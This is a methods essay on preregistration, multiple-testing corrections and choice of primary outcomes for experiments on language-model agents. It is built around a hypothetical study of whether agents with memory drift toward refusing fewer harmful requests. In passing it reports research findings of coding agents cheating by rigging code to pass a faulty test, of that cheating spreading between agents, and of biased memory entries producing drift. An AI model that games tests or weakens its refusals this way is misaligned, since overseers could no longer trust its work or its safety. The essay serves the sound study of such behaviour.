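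Some deviations are innocent. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra child by mistake and reported it. Other teams ran into problems they couldn't have foreseen. Claesen and colleagues counted deviations without trying to estimate how many changed a conclusion. Their figures show that readers couldn't trust the badge without reading the plan, but not that 24 of the 27 findings were unreliable.

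Later studies found similar problems. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four papers, 28% of the sample, either followed their plan or disclosed all the changes. Maziarz cites van den Akker and colleagues, who found that about half of preregistered psychology studies did not report all the hypotheses in their plans. Dropping hypotheses is especially harmful in a study with many tests. If a team registers 60 tests and reports only the 40 most interesting, readers will correct for 40 tests instead of 60.

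Some gaps in a preregistered plan are nobody's fault, because researchers can't plan for choices they don't notice. Maziarz describes a study by van Drimmelen and colleagues, who watched medical researchers carry out a preregistered trial in the Netherlands. The researchers made some decisions without noticing that there was an alternative. Similarly, a team studying agents may not think about how to handle replies that hit a length limit until it gets the first empty reply.

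### When another run costs almost nothing

A team that studies agents can run the experiment in private, look at the results, and then register the version that worked. This is harder in studies of people, where the data usually don't exist at registration and take months to collect.

Choosing which specification to register from pilot results is less harmful than it sounds if the team then collects new data. Suppose it tries all 108 specifications for malware refusals on 100 pilot runs, registers the most promising one, and tests it on 100 new runs whose agents have built up their own memories. If memory has no effect, the registered test has only a 5% chance of a false positive, because the luck that made the pilot result look promising doesn't carry over to the new runs.

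Preregistration doesn't protect against a false result when the new data depend on the pilot. Having 50 agents work through 200 tasks each means running 10,000 tasks, while asking them 20 more questions is quick, so a team might keep the 50 memories from the pilot and only repeat the questions. If those memories made the agents unusually compliant in the pilot, they will have the same effect again, and the registered test will reproduce the false result. A team can also repeat the registered study and report only the attempt that succeeded. With ten attempts on a stable agent, the chance of at least one significant result is 40%.

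New runs don't correct a systematic measurement error. If the grader scores refusals that mention earlier tasks as partial compliance, every new group of agents with memory will appear to have drifted. A team that tried several graders and preregistered this one would get the same false result each time, and adding runs would make the p-value smaller.

Horton and colleagues, who in 2023 proposed using language models as simulated participants in economics, argue that preregistration works when experiments are expensive. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that low cost is the reason to register, since registration can supply some of the friction that expense used to provide. Vaccaro adds that reanalysing published studies is also almost free, yet researchers widely accept registries for literature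 reviews.

Horton and colleagues could answer that anyone who doubts a cheap experiment can cheaply rerun it with a different prompt, and that a failed rerun is more informative than a preregistration's date stamp. Vaccaro's response to a similar argument about publishing code is that shared code lets others reproduce what the researchers reported but doesn't reveal what else they tried, and few reviewers have the time or money to explore the alternatives. Vaccaro's argument is stronger, particularly for drift. A questionnaire may cost a dollar to rerun, but 10,000 agent tasks cost much more, so outsiders will rarely repeat the whole experiment.

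Vaccaro admits that researchers can explore widely and then register only the polished version. The proposed remedy is to describe the pilot's history in the registration: how many prompts the team tried, which models it tested, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. The team also attests that it hasn't begun collecting data for the registered study. If it needs a pilot to settle a detail, it can register in stages and state in advance how it will respond to each possible result. For instance, it might commit to using harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

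A dishonest team can lie about all of this, as Vaccaro concedes, though a false statement on the record is riskier than silence. The disclosure probably helps honest teams more. A researcher who must write "we tried fifteen questionnaires and chose the one with the largest shift" is likely to notice the problem while there is still time to test the other fourteen.

### Choosing a favourable design before registering

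Maziarz raises a different objection, which would apply even if every team wrote a complete plan and followed it exactly. Researchers often know in advance which designs tend to produce which results, so they can register a design that is likely to contradict the existing literature. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking", and researchers have a reason to do it because they have an incentive to publish something new.

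Maziarz gives the choice of placebo as an example. Some older allergy drugs have noticeable side effects, such as a dry mouth, so patients can guess they are taking the real drug. A placebo that also causes a dry mouth would prevent this, but researchers who expect it to shrink the apparent benefit can register a trial with an ordinary sugar pill instead. In a drift study, a team that knows long prompts reduce refusals could register a comparison between agents with long memories and agents with none, and leave out a control group given irrelevant text of equal length. Even with a complete plan and a correct p-value, the team could then mistake an effect of prompt length for an effect of memory.

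Maziarz is more concerned with whole fields than with single studies. If 20 teams each run a registered test of an effect that doesn't exist, one should appear to find it by chance. If the teams also choose different designs in search of novelty, Maziarz expects their results to conflict more often than chance alone would predict, because design affects results. He cites Holzmeister and colleagues, who found that differences in design contribute about as much to the variation between social science results as differences in analysis.

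This shows that a registered study can still have a misleading design, and that one registered result shouldn't settle a question. It gives less reason to doubt registration itself. Conflicting results from different designs can be informative if readers can see what each team did, and a complete plan makes that easier to see. Maziarz himself accepts that registration makes p-hacking harder within a study.

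Vaccaro answers the complaint that any single registered specification is arbitrary, but doesn't discuss the related problem of pre-hacking. A team can register a set of models, prompts and settings, along with a rule for combining the results, and then report all of them. Vaccaro's anchoring experiment, with its 2,430 specifications, shows why this is useful. Registering a set limits how much a team can gain from picking one favourable prompt. It doesn't help if every specification lacks the same control group, and only a reviewer who reads the plan is likely to catch that.

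### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

If private trials are the problem, a team can promise to test its claim on a model that nobody can try yet. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose the following procedure:

1. Develop the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Register them, along with rules that determine which future models are eligible.
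3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model and report the result.

To test this, Thomas and colleagues needed tasks with known answers, where any "finding" would be false. In the first, a model labelled 100 scientific peer reviews as written by a human or by AI. All the reviews dated from 2020, before public chatbots, so none should have been labelled as AI. In the second, the model read food diaries for 100 pairs of consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the days, so the later day should have had fewer calories about half the time.

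Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. Some configurations contained leading instructions, such as a hint that people make healthier choices on the second day, while others changed the temperature or presented ten items at once. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or judged the second day lower in at least 53% of the pairs. They then checked whether the same configuration worked on the next model released.

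| Task | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model | Share blocked (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% (53.5% to 87.5%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% (58.2% to 83.7%) |

Most of these results are retrospective, but Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice and preregistered an experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had worked on the model released just before the registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 97%.

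The food diary results need careful interpretation because a result counted as a hack at only 53%. With 100 pairs, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 59%, and only two of the 184 usable results reached that. Most of the "hacks" were therefore small shifts that could easily be chance. About a quarter of all usable results were at or above 53%, so if success on one model didn't help predict success on the next, roughly three-quarters of the hacks would fail on the next model. The actual failure rate was close to that. This supports the procedure in one respect, since searching the old models gained the imaginary cheat almost nothing. But we can't infer much from it about large, deliberate distortions.

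The peer review results are more worrying because 26% of the successful hacks also worked on the next model, even though only about 12% of all usable results counted as hacks. Four of the six hacks that carried over involved presenting ten reviews at once, which suggests that several models share the same weakness. A team studying drift should expect the same problem with prompt length. If long prompts reduce refusals in most models, the next model will probably show the same false drift, and the team can detect it only with a control group.

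Thomas and colleagues also tested some ways to beat the procedure. When the cheat always registered the configuration with the strongest effect on the current model, or the one that had worked on the most models so far, at least 60% of hacks still failed. When all the models came from a single company, at least half failed, although some of those samples were very small. The procedure didn't seem to hide real effects. When the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower, the effect showed up with the next model about as often as it did in a second measurement with the same model.

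Waiting for a newer model isn't enough, because a researcher could search for a hack on that model too. Four of the six models released after the registration had at least one configuration that worked. A researcher could also register many configurations in secret and reveal only the winner. Eleven independent attempts at the 5% level would give a 43% chance of at least one false positive. Thomas and colleagues reply that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate registrations and OSF eventually makes every registration public, but these measures work only if someone looks for the other registrations.

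For someone registering on a random day in the study period, the median wait for the next eligible model was only about ten days. A drift team would then need to build up new memories with that model, which could easily take longer.

The procedure suits general claims about agents. For example, the claim that memories of harmless work make language-model agents refuse fewer harmful requests should apply to the next model too, so a new model is a fair test. Zhao and colleagues found such an effect in all seven of their models, and their result would be a good candidate for the procedure. A failure on the next model would be harder to interpret, because it might mean either that the original finding was false or that the new model's developers had fixed the weakness.

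Preregistering a test on a model that hasn't been released yet works much less well for claims about one deployed agent. If a company wants to know whether the assistant it has run since March has become less cautious, it can't find out by testing a different model released in June, because the assistant could have drifted while the new model stays stable, or the reverse. The company can instead register its analysis now and apply it to data from the same assistant's next month of work. This prevents the company from choosing an analysis to fit that month's results, but it doesn't rule out quirks of the assistant's model or of the grader.

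### Two registrations under strain

In two AI studies from 2026, the researchers deviated from their detailed plans. Both disclosed the deviations, so readers can work out which conclusions depend on them.

Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, tested whether language models withhold medical information from patients that they give to doctors. Six models answered 60 scenarios ten times each, for a total of 3,600 responses. Claude Opus 4.6 was to score every response for "omission harm", from 0 to 4, using a detailed checklist. Gringras registered eight hypotheses on OSF, and an appendix to the paper compares the plan with what happened. The main differences were these:

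| Registered plan | What Gringras did |
|---|---|
| Score all 3,600 responses with the checklist | Scored 245 of them |
| Leave out data from pilots | Added 540 scores from a pilot, 69% of the total |
| Use no system prompt | Told the models that they were helpful assistants |
| Test omission harm on scenario averages, without empty replies | Tested single responses and gave empty replies the worst score |
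| Compare the most and least safety-trained models with a permutation test | Described the patterns without a test |
| Have physicians check the checklist scores, and revise the prompt if agreement was poor | Did not run this check |

At least one conclusion changed. All six models showed significant omission harm in the main analysis, but only five did under the registered analysis, the exception being GPT-5.2 (p = 0.08). The difference matters because GPT-5.2's empty replies probably had little to do with withholding information. In the full experiment, 85 of its 86 empty replies had used up the maximum output length.

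The lack of the registered physician check leaves a larger doubt. Two physicians graded 100 responses, but they used a different scoring guide, and only seven of those responses also had checklist scores. On those seven, the checklist average was 1.43, while the physicians' averages were 0.14 and 0.00. Seven responses are too few to draw a conclusion, and the different guides explain part of the gap, but the registered check might have uncovered this kind of disagreement.

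The central finding holds up better. Patients received less complete answers than doctors, by 0.38 points on average (p = 0.003), although the plan didn't include this combined test. Three of the five registered tests of separate models were significant after Holm's correction. A second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored all the responses from the full experiment and found a smaller gap of 0.22 points (p = 0.0014). So there is good evidence that a gap exists, but its size depends heavily on the judge. Preregistration also kept a failed prediction visible. Gringras had expected larger gaps in models with more safety training, and found no support for this.

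In the other study, the plan included Holm's correction, but the analysis code left it out. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, registered five hypotheses and published the code before the main experiment. The aim was to reproduce a finding about models that reason step by step. At each step, one can sample several final answers and measure how much they disagree, which is called entropy. The original study reported that answers are more often correct when entropy falls at every step, but that the total size of the fall doesn't matter.

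Cochran noticed the omission and applied the correction afterwards. The largest of the four p-values in the family was 0.0000092, so all of them passed and no verdict changed. An earlier revision had corrected for 16 tests from all the models, although the plan named a smaller family. The plan also didn't specify whether one hypothesis, tested on two sets of problems, counted as one test or two. Cochran counted it as two, which is stricter. If the p-values had been near 0.01, any of these choices could have decided the result.

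A separate coding error did change a verdict. Cochran had planned to test whether a learned filter lets through fewer wrong answers than a simple rule when both accept the same share of answers. Because many answers had tied scores, the code let the filter accept more answers than the rule in several cases. Cochran first reported no significant improvement. After Cochran added a tie-breaker so that both accepted equal shares, as planned, the filter met its registered criterion on both sets of problems for the main model.

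Correcting code until a null result becomes positive would normally look like p-hacking. Here the plan had specified equal shares before the data existed, so readers can see that the correction brought the analysis closer to the plan. They still have to accept a tie rule that Cochran chose after seeing the first result.

Cochran could have caught the missing correction by running the full code on simulated data with no real effects before registering. The four tests would have produced at least one false positive in up to about 19% of the simulations, when Holm's correction should have kept the rate to 5% or less.

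## Choosing the primary outcome

If a team rests its main claim on a single primary outcome, it avoids questions about how many tests to count, such as the one Cochran faced. In the hypothetical drift study, with 60 dimensions and 50 runs per group, that outcome could be a change in one dimension, in an index of related dimensions, or in the whole profile of scores. The team could also name a few dimensions and correct for multiple testing. Each option can miss drift that another would easily find.

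### One dimension with a predicted direction

The simplest primary outcome supports a narrow claim, such as "agents with memory of 200 tasks refuse fewer malware requests than new agents do". With n runs per group, the test statistic is

z = d / √(2/n),

where d is the standardized difference between the groups. With 50 runs per group, a two-sided test has about 70% power for a true shift of d = 0.5. A one-sided test, which counts only a fall in refusals, raises this to 80% at the same 5% level.

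That gain comes from a looser standard. A two-sided test at 5% has a 2.5% chance of falsely finding a fall, and the one-sided test doubles that chance. In *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new drugs, says it generally holds the chance of a false favourable finding at 2.5%, whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. A drift team that follows this rule gains no power by predicting a direction, but the prediction does prevent it from later presenting a rise in refusals as support for its theory.

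Testing a single dimension misses drift in the others, so it makes sense only when earlier evidence singles out that dimension. Malware refusals, unlike an arbitrary persona trait, meet this condition because Shao and colleagues found a large drop in them.

A test of averages also misses runs that drift in opposite directions. Dima and colleagues compared text features with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It therefore also detects changes in spread or shape, but it usually has less power than a t-test to detect a simple shift in the average.

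### An index of related dimensions

An index supports a broader claim, such as "agents with memory refuse fewer harmful requests overall". To build one, the team divides each dimension by its standard deviation within the groups, flips the sign of any dimension it expects to move in the opposite direction, and averages the results for each run. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the dimensions with the widest spread from dominating the index.

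If each of k dimensions shifts by δ standard deviations, and every pair has a correlation of ρ within the groups, the standardized shift in the index is

d = δ × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

Suppose the index averages ten dimensions with a pairwise correlation of 0.3, and each shifts by 0.2 standard deviations. The average shift is also 0.2, but the index has a standard deviation of only √((1 + 9 × 0.3)/10) = 0.61, because averaging cancels some of the noise. The standardized shift is therefore 0.2/0.61, or about 0.33. With 50 runs per group, power is 37% for the index and 17% for a single dimension. Reaching 80% power requires 146 runs per group for the index and 393 for a single dimension.

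Adding more dimensions would hardly help. Averaging doesn't remove the noise that the dimensions share, so the index's standardized shift can't exceed 0.2/√0.3, or about 0.37, however many dimensions it contains.

If one dimension shifts by 0.4 and the other nine stay the same, an index that averages all ten moves by only 0.04. The standardized shift in the index is about 0.07, and a test of it has 6% power, barely above the false positive rate. A test of that dimension alone would have 51% power. About six of the ten dimensions would have to shift by 0.4 before a test of the index had as much power as a test of one of them.

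If five dimensions rise by 0.2 and five fall by 0.2, the shifts cancel and the index doesn't move. But if the team had correctly predicted which five would fall and reversed their signs, the standardized shift would be 0.76 and the power 96%. Reversing the signs keeps the real shifts from cancelling and cancels much of the shared noise. An index of absolute changes wouldn't require such a prediction, but it would need the no-drift reference described earlier.

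Medical trials use two kinds of combined outcome. A multi-component endpoint combines several scores for each patient, as the drift index does for each run. A composite endpoint records whether any of several events happened. A drift study could use a composite by recording whether an agent complied with at least one of 100 dangerous requests.

Both kinds can hide important differences between their components. The FDA gives the example of RENAAL, a trial whose composite was a doubling of serum creatinine (a sign of kidney damage), end-stage kidney disease or death. Of patients' first events, 52% were creatinine doublings, 19% end-stage disease and 29% deaths. A drug could improve such a composite mainly by preventing the mildest event, even while deaths rose. Similarly, a refusal index could fall because agents write more crude jokes, even if they become more careful about weapons. The categories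 in an index should therefore be about equally serious, and the team should report each one. It needs to correct for these extra results if it claims drift in a particular category, but not if they only help explain the change in the index.

### A test of the whole profile

An omnibus test asks whether anything in a set of dimensions changed. Hotelling's T² is the standard test for averages:

T² = (n/2) × Δᵀ S⁻¹ Δ.

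Here Δ is the list of differences between the group averages, and S is the matrix of variances and covariances within the groups. With one dimension, T² is the square of the ordinary t-statistic. With several, it also accounts for the correlations between them. If two dimensions usually rise together, T² gives more weight to a change in which they move in opposite directions than to one in which both rise.

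In the ten-dimension example, T² has 14% power when every dimension rises by 0.2 and 25% when only one rises by 0.4. Its power is highest, at 68%, when five dimensions rise and five fall by 0.2, a change the simple index cannot detect.

A significant T² is evidence only that the profile changed. It doesn't show which dimensions changed or whether the agent became more dangerous. The permutation test described earlier, which compares the largest of the 60 statistics with shuffled data, also covers the whole battery, and it identifies the dimensions that changed.

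T² is a poor choice for testing all 60 dimensions at once, because the team would have to estimate 1,770 correlations from 100 runs. If one dimension shifted by d = 0.8 and every pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.3, T² would detect the shift only about 27% of the time. Sixty separate tests with a Bonferroni correction would detect it more than 70% of the time.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is an alternative that doesn't require estimating those correlations. It scores how similar each pair of runs is across all dimensions, then compares the average similarity within groups with the average similarity between groups. The team gets a p-value by shuffling the group labels. With a suitable measure of similarity, MMD can in principle detect any difference between two distributions, including changes in spread and correlation.

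Tests that compare one variable at a time can't detect a change that affects only the correlation between variables, because each variable's own distribution stays the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example in which the correlation between two variables rises from 0 to 0.2, and such tests don't detect the change even with 50,000 samples.

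A team should choose its omnibus test according to the kind of drift it expects, because no test is best for every kind. *ASK-NN* (2026) compared several tests on simulated data. Hotelling's T² and MMD detected shifts in averages most often, but a new test based on nearest neighbours did best when only the spread changed.

### Many corrected tests or one multivariate test

Machine learning researchers have a similar problem when they check whether new data still resemble a model's training data. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered two image datasets in ten ways, such as adding noise or rotating the images. They converted each image into a list of numbers and looked for changes by running a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each number with a Bonferroni correction and, separately, a single MMD test on all the numbers together.

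The researchers were surprised that the separate tests did about as well as MMD despite the heavy correction. With 100 altered images, the best version of the separate tests detected 47% of the shifts and the best version of MMD detected 43%. With 1,000 images, the figures were 70% and 61%.

The ranking depended on which numbers represented the images. The best separate tests used an image classifier's estimated probability for each type of object. On those probabilities, with 100 images, they outperformed MMD by 47% to 35%. On numbers from an untrained neural network, MMD did better, by 43% to 33%. So the result doesn't show that separate tests are better in general, and a drift team should choose the numbers it tests at least as carefully as the test itself.

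The separate tests also detected a change that Rabanser and colleagues hadn't made. The training and test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, came from different distributions. To find out why, the researchers had to inspect the most unusual images. These were often sixes, which leaned slightly to the right in the training set. The difference was highly significant (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰) but harmless to the classifier. A significant omnibus test of an agent's values could likewise reflect a harmless change.

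Newer work on a much larger dataset favours the multivariate test. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) closely reproduced Rabanser and colleagues' results, then added artificial changes to a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, and tested 11 of its columns. When the changes were strong, a fast version of MMD detected them 80.4% of the time, with a false positive rate of 3.2%. The separate tests with a Bonferroni correction raised an alarm every time, whether or not anything had changed.

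The problem came from some columns that worked like identification numbers, not from the correction. Because of how the researchers had drawn their samples, these columns always differed between the old data and the new. One such column is enough to trigger a rule that raises an alarm when any column changes. A drift battery that included manipulation checks would have the same problem.

When the changes flipped less than 0.6% of the labels, neither MMD nor the other test that could handle the full table reliably distinguished changed data from unchanged data. Agent studies have far fewer observations, so a null result from an omnibus test is weak evidence that an agent is stable.

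### A few named outcomes

A team that has good reasons to expect drift in two or three outcomes can name each as primary and use Holm's correction. It can then claim drift in whichever ones are significant after the correction. Researchers often call these "co-primary" outcomes, but the FDA reserves that term for outcomes that must all show an effect. When an effect on any one is enough, the FDA calls them a primary endpoint family. The team should state in its preregistration which of the two it means.

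A study has much less power when its claim requires every outcome to be significant than when any one is enough. Suppose three unrelated dimensions each shift by d = 0.5 in a study with 50 runs per group. The chance that at least one is significant under Holm's correction is about 89%. If the claim requires all three, each can be tested at the full 5% level, because there is only one way to succeed, but the chance that all three are significant is about 34%. The FDA rejects loosening the level to 6% or 7% to compensate. It suggests enlarging the trial instead, and warns against requiring more than two outcomes to succeed unless there is a strong clinical reason.

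Requiring success on two outcomes makes sense when the claim covers both, as in "agents changed both what they say they value and how they act". One success is enough to support the claim that an agent drifted on at least one outcome.

A team that names only a few dimensions will miss drift in the ones it leaves out, and naming three instead of one also lowers power somewhat. If only one of the three shifts, by 0.5, power is about 53%, compared with 70% if the team had named that dimension alone.

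The table gives the approximate chance of a significant result for the ten-dimension example, with 50 runs per group and two-sided tests.

| Primary outcome | All ten rise by 0.2 | One rises by 0.4 | Five rise and five fall by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension | 17% | 51% if it is the right one, otherwise 5% | 17% |
| Index of all ten | 37% | 6% | 5% |
| Hotelling's T² on all ten | 14% | 25% | 68% |
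| Three dimensions with Holm's correction | 20% | 36% if they include the right one, otherwise 5% | 22% |

All these figures are low because the shifts are small. No primary outcome can make 50 runs per group enough to detect shifts of 0.2 in general. But the right one can increase power severalfold, and researchers can pick it only if they have some idea of what the drift will look like.

### How drug regulators rank outcomes

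A study can measure all 60 dimensions without giving them equal status. The FDA sorts the endpoints of a drug trial into three ranks. Primary endpoints establish whether the drug works. Secondary endpoints can support further claims, but only if the trial succeeds on its primary endpoints. The 5% error allowance must cover both ranks together. The remaining endpoints are exploratory and need no correction, because they generally don't support conclusions.

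These rules are still current. The FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which runs to 20 October 2026, lists no replacement for the 2022 document. The June 2026 draft *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* still refers drug companies to that document for handling multiple endpoints.

A fixed-sequence test is the simplest way to pass the error allowance down the ranking. The team lists its outcomes in order and tests the first at the full 5% level. If that result is significant, the team tests the second, also at 5%, and continues down the list until a result is not significant.

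The tests need no further correction. The team can make a false claim only if it reaches the first outcome on the list that hasn't really changed and finds it significant, which happens at most 5% of the time. If that test isn't significant, the team stops and can't make any false claims further down.

The drawback is that testing stops at the first failure. In an example from the FDA, the first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and the second has 0.001. The second doesn't count as significant, although it would have passed a Bonferroni correction for two tests. A team studying drift should therefore start with an outcome that is important and likely to show any drift that exists.

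Gatekeeping applies the same idea to groups of outcomes. In serial gatekeeping, the team tests the secondary outcomes only if every primary outcome is significant, while parallel gatekeeping requires at least one to be significant.

Suppose the drift team has two primary outcomes, a refusal index and a sabotage index, and tests each at 2.5%. The p-values are 0.004 for the refusal index and 0.30 for the sabotage index. Only the refusal index is significant, so only its 2.5% passes to the secondary outcomes, which might be three refusal categories. Under Holm's correction, the smallest of their p-values must be below 0.025/3, or about 0.0083, for that category to be significant. If both indices had been significant, the secondary outcomes would have had the full 5%.

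The team couldn't do this if it used the ordinary Holm method for the two indices. Under Holm, a success on the refusal index raises the sabotage index's significance level from 2.5% to 5%. If the sabotage index then fails, none of the 5% is left for testing the secondary outcomes. The FDA notes that some companies use the less powerful Bonferroni correction for their primary endpoints to keep more power for the secondary ones.

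A safety team should still follow up strong results further down the ranking. If the primary outcome shows no significant change and refusals of dangerous chemistry requests fall with a p-value of 0.001, the team can't claim confirmed drift, but it should test those refusals again in new runs.

### Weighing the harm against the cost of measuring it

The most harmful kind of drift is the natural primary outcome, but it may be too rare to measure. Suppose 1% of new agents and 3% of agents with memory would complete a seriously dangerous task. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take more than 750 runs per group. Deaths pose the same problem in some clinical trials, and the FDA recommends including the rare event in a composite primary endpoint and also naming it as a secondary endpoint.

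A team can also divide its 5% error allowance according to harm. With two primary outcomes, it might test refusals at 4% and stated values at 1%. With 50 runs per group and a true shift of 0.5, power would be about 66% for refusals and 45% for stated values. Refusals, the more important outcome, would have only slightly less power than if they were tested at the full 5%.

The potential harm also determines how large a shift matters. In its 2026 draft, the FDA notes that a large trial can find a significant effect that is too small to matter to patients, while even a small effect on survival may be important. For some vaccine trials, the FDA considers it critical to show that the effect reaches a minimum size. If a team studying drift decided that falls in malware refusals of less than 2 percentage points didn't matter, it could test whether the fall exceeded 2 points instead of 0. The original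 result, a fall of 4 points with a standard error of 2, would then be only one standard error above the minimum and far from significant.

A team that picks a dimension without earlier evidence that it drifts should use a stricter significance level or plan a second confirmatory study. If one in ten candidate dimensions really drifts and a study has 80% power, about 36% of results significant at the 5% level will be false positives. That share falls to about 6% if half of the candidates drift. The FDA may likewise expect a stricter level when there was little reason beforehand to think a drug would work.

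Among equally important outcomes, the team should prefer the one it can measure most precisely. In the hypothetical study, each run's malware score comes from 20 requests and has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the requests are about equally hard and agents refuse 90% of them, chance variation over 20 requests accounts for roughly 45% of the variance. Using 80 requests would reduce the standard deviation to about 8.1 points, so detecting a 4-point fall would take about 65 runs per group instead of 98. Adding requests usually takes far fewer resources than building up another agent's memory, so it is often the most efficient way to gain power.

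A consistent score can still be a poor outcome if it isn't sensitive to change. If an agent refuses every self-harm prompt every time, for example, a moderate weakening of its caution may not show. Requests that new agents usually, but not always, refuse make the score more sensitive, although they also make it noisier. The team can use a pilot to find a good balance, provided it then tests the final set of requests on new runs.

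### Stated values or actions

For most safety claims, the primary outcome should be the agent's actions rather than its stated values. Drug regulators similarly distinguish clinical endpoints, such as survival, from surrogate endpoints, such as a laboratory measure expected to predict survival. The FDA prefers clinical endpoints when they are feasible and requires evidence that a surrogate predicts the clinical outcome. In a drift study, a value questionnaire is a surrogate if the concern is what the agent will do.

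There is only weak evidence that questionnaires predict behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models personality questionnaires and tasks adapted from psychology, such as a card game that measures risk-taking. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% expected by chance.

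They also tested whether changing what a model says about itself changes what it does, which is more relevant to drift. Prompts that described an agreeable persona greatly raised the models' self-reported agreeableness. But the models were hardly more likely to give in when a user disagreed with their answer to a moral dilemma (p = 0.67). Researchers who measured drift only with the questionnaire would have found a large change and might have wrongly concluded that the models would behave differently.

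Newer models may be more consistent. In the largest Qwen model that Han and colleagues tested, 82% of the links between questionnaire scores and behaviour went in the expected direction. Still, a team should show that a questionnaire predicts behaviour in its own agents before using it as a substitute for measuring that behaviour.

Questionnaires aren't necessarily more reliable either, as the effects of rewording in *Knowing But Not Doing* showed.

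Actions are an imperfect measure of values because they also depend on ability. An agent that has learned to program better may complete more malware requests even if it is no more willing to help. The refusal rate is therefore a better primary outcome than the rate of successful attacks for a claim about values, but successful attacks matter more for a claim about danger to the public, whatever causes them.

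Stated values should be the primary outcome when the claim is about what the agent says. For example, someone studying whether a long-running assistant starts to promote political views to its users should measure its statements. For a general safety study of agents with memory, a better choice is an index of refusals across equally serious categories, with stated values as secondary outcomes.

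## A worked preregistration for a drift experiment

Once a team has chosen a refusal index as its primary outcome, it still has dozens of smaller choices to make, such as which model version to use and how to treat empty replies. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, made such choices in advance for 17 experiments on how cheating spreads among coding agents.

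### Seventeen committed protocols

Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. An agent could report the fault or, against its instructions, cheat by writing code rigged to pass the test. Of the agents that saw in a shared record that a teammate had cheated and had the work accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

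Before each experiment, Vaid wrote a protocol that fixed the design, the sample size, one primary outcome, the comparisons and the analysis code. The primary outcome was usually a cheat that a program flagged and a language model confirmed without being given the experimental condition. Vaid chose the sample sizes by simulating experiments with the cheating rates from earlier ones, and most experiments had 84 agents per condition. Holm's correction covered all the comparisons within an experiment.

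Each hypothesis also had a prediction interval, a range in which the new result should fall. If 8 of 84 agents cheated in an earlier experiment, between about 2 and 17 of the next 84 should cheat under the same conditions. The range is wide because both samples are subject to chance. Recording the range in advance stops a researcher from claiming afterwards that 25 cheating agents were expected.

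The protocols have some limits. Vaid kept them in the project's own repository and will release them with the published article, so readers can't yet compare them with the results. In the first experiment, 22% of the program's flags were wrong, and Vaid then revised the program. Vaid planned the pooled analysis of all the experiments only after they had finished, but before fitting the first pooled model. Vaid treats the tests within each experiment as the confirmatory ones. Holm's correction is applied separately within each experiment, so if nothing had any effect, 17 independent experiments would have a 58% chance of at least one false positive.

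These problems might explain a fall of two or three percentage points in an agent's refusals, but a difference between 94% and 4% is far too large for them to explain.

### The registration, field by field

The hypothetical drift study with 50 runs per group can serve as a pilot. For the confirmatory study, the team keeps the same 60 dimensions and registers the following plan. It uses the fields of Vaccaro's template with a few additions.

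| Field | What the team registers |
|---|---|
| Claim | After 200 tasks, agents with memory refuse fewer seriously harmful requests than agents given unrelated text of the same length |
| Model | Exact version name, access dates, temperature, and limits on tokens and tool calls |
| Groups | 105 runs with memory, 105 with unrelated text and 105 with neither, tested in random order over the same two weeks |
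| Memory system | Empty at the start; one summary stored per task; the five most relevant summaries added to each prompt; a separate random sequence of tasks for each run |
| Prompts | Full text of every instruction, request and questionnaire; each question goes to a copy of the run, which the team then discards |
| Grading | One exact model version with its full instructions and no information about the groups; people also label 1,000 replies from each of the two groups in the main comparison |
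| Primary outcome | Average refusal rate over ten categories: malware, network intrusion, attacks on power supplies, attacks on water supplies, explosives, chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological weapons, human trafficking and contract killing |
| Secondary outcomes | Value scales for security, conformity and benevolence, tested with Holm's correction only if the index falls significantly |
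| Exploratory outcomes | The other 47 dimensions (17 value scales, 10 persona traits and 20 refusal categories), with a false discovery rate of 10% under Benjamini-Hochberg |
| Exclusions | One retry for an empty or cut-off reply, which then counts as missing; runs with more than 5% missing replies drop out |
| Unit and test | One score per run; a two-sided t-test at the 5% level between the runs with memory and the runs with unrelated text |
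| Checks | Runs with neither memory nor extra text refuse between 87.9% and 92.1% on average; a planted memory lowers the index |
| Pilot history | Four sets of requests, two graders and three retrieval rules tried; the team chose the ten categories after seeing the pilot results |
| Amendments | Dated, with the reason and a list of the results the team had already seen |

Vaccaro asks for an exact version name because a label such as "GPT-4" covers several models. Since a provider may change a model's behaviour without changing its name, Vaccaro also recommends keeping complete logs of inputs and outputs. The limits on tokens and tool calls matter because an agent allowed more of either may choose a different strategy.

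The preregistration needs to describe the memory system in as much detail as the model. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* found that even a small share of biased entries could produce nearly the maximum drift. If the team switched from retrieving five summaries to ten, one influential summary could appear in many more prompts.

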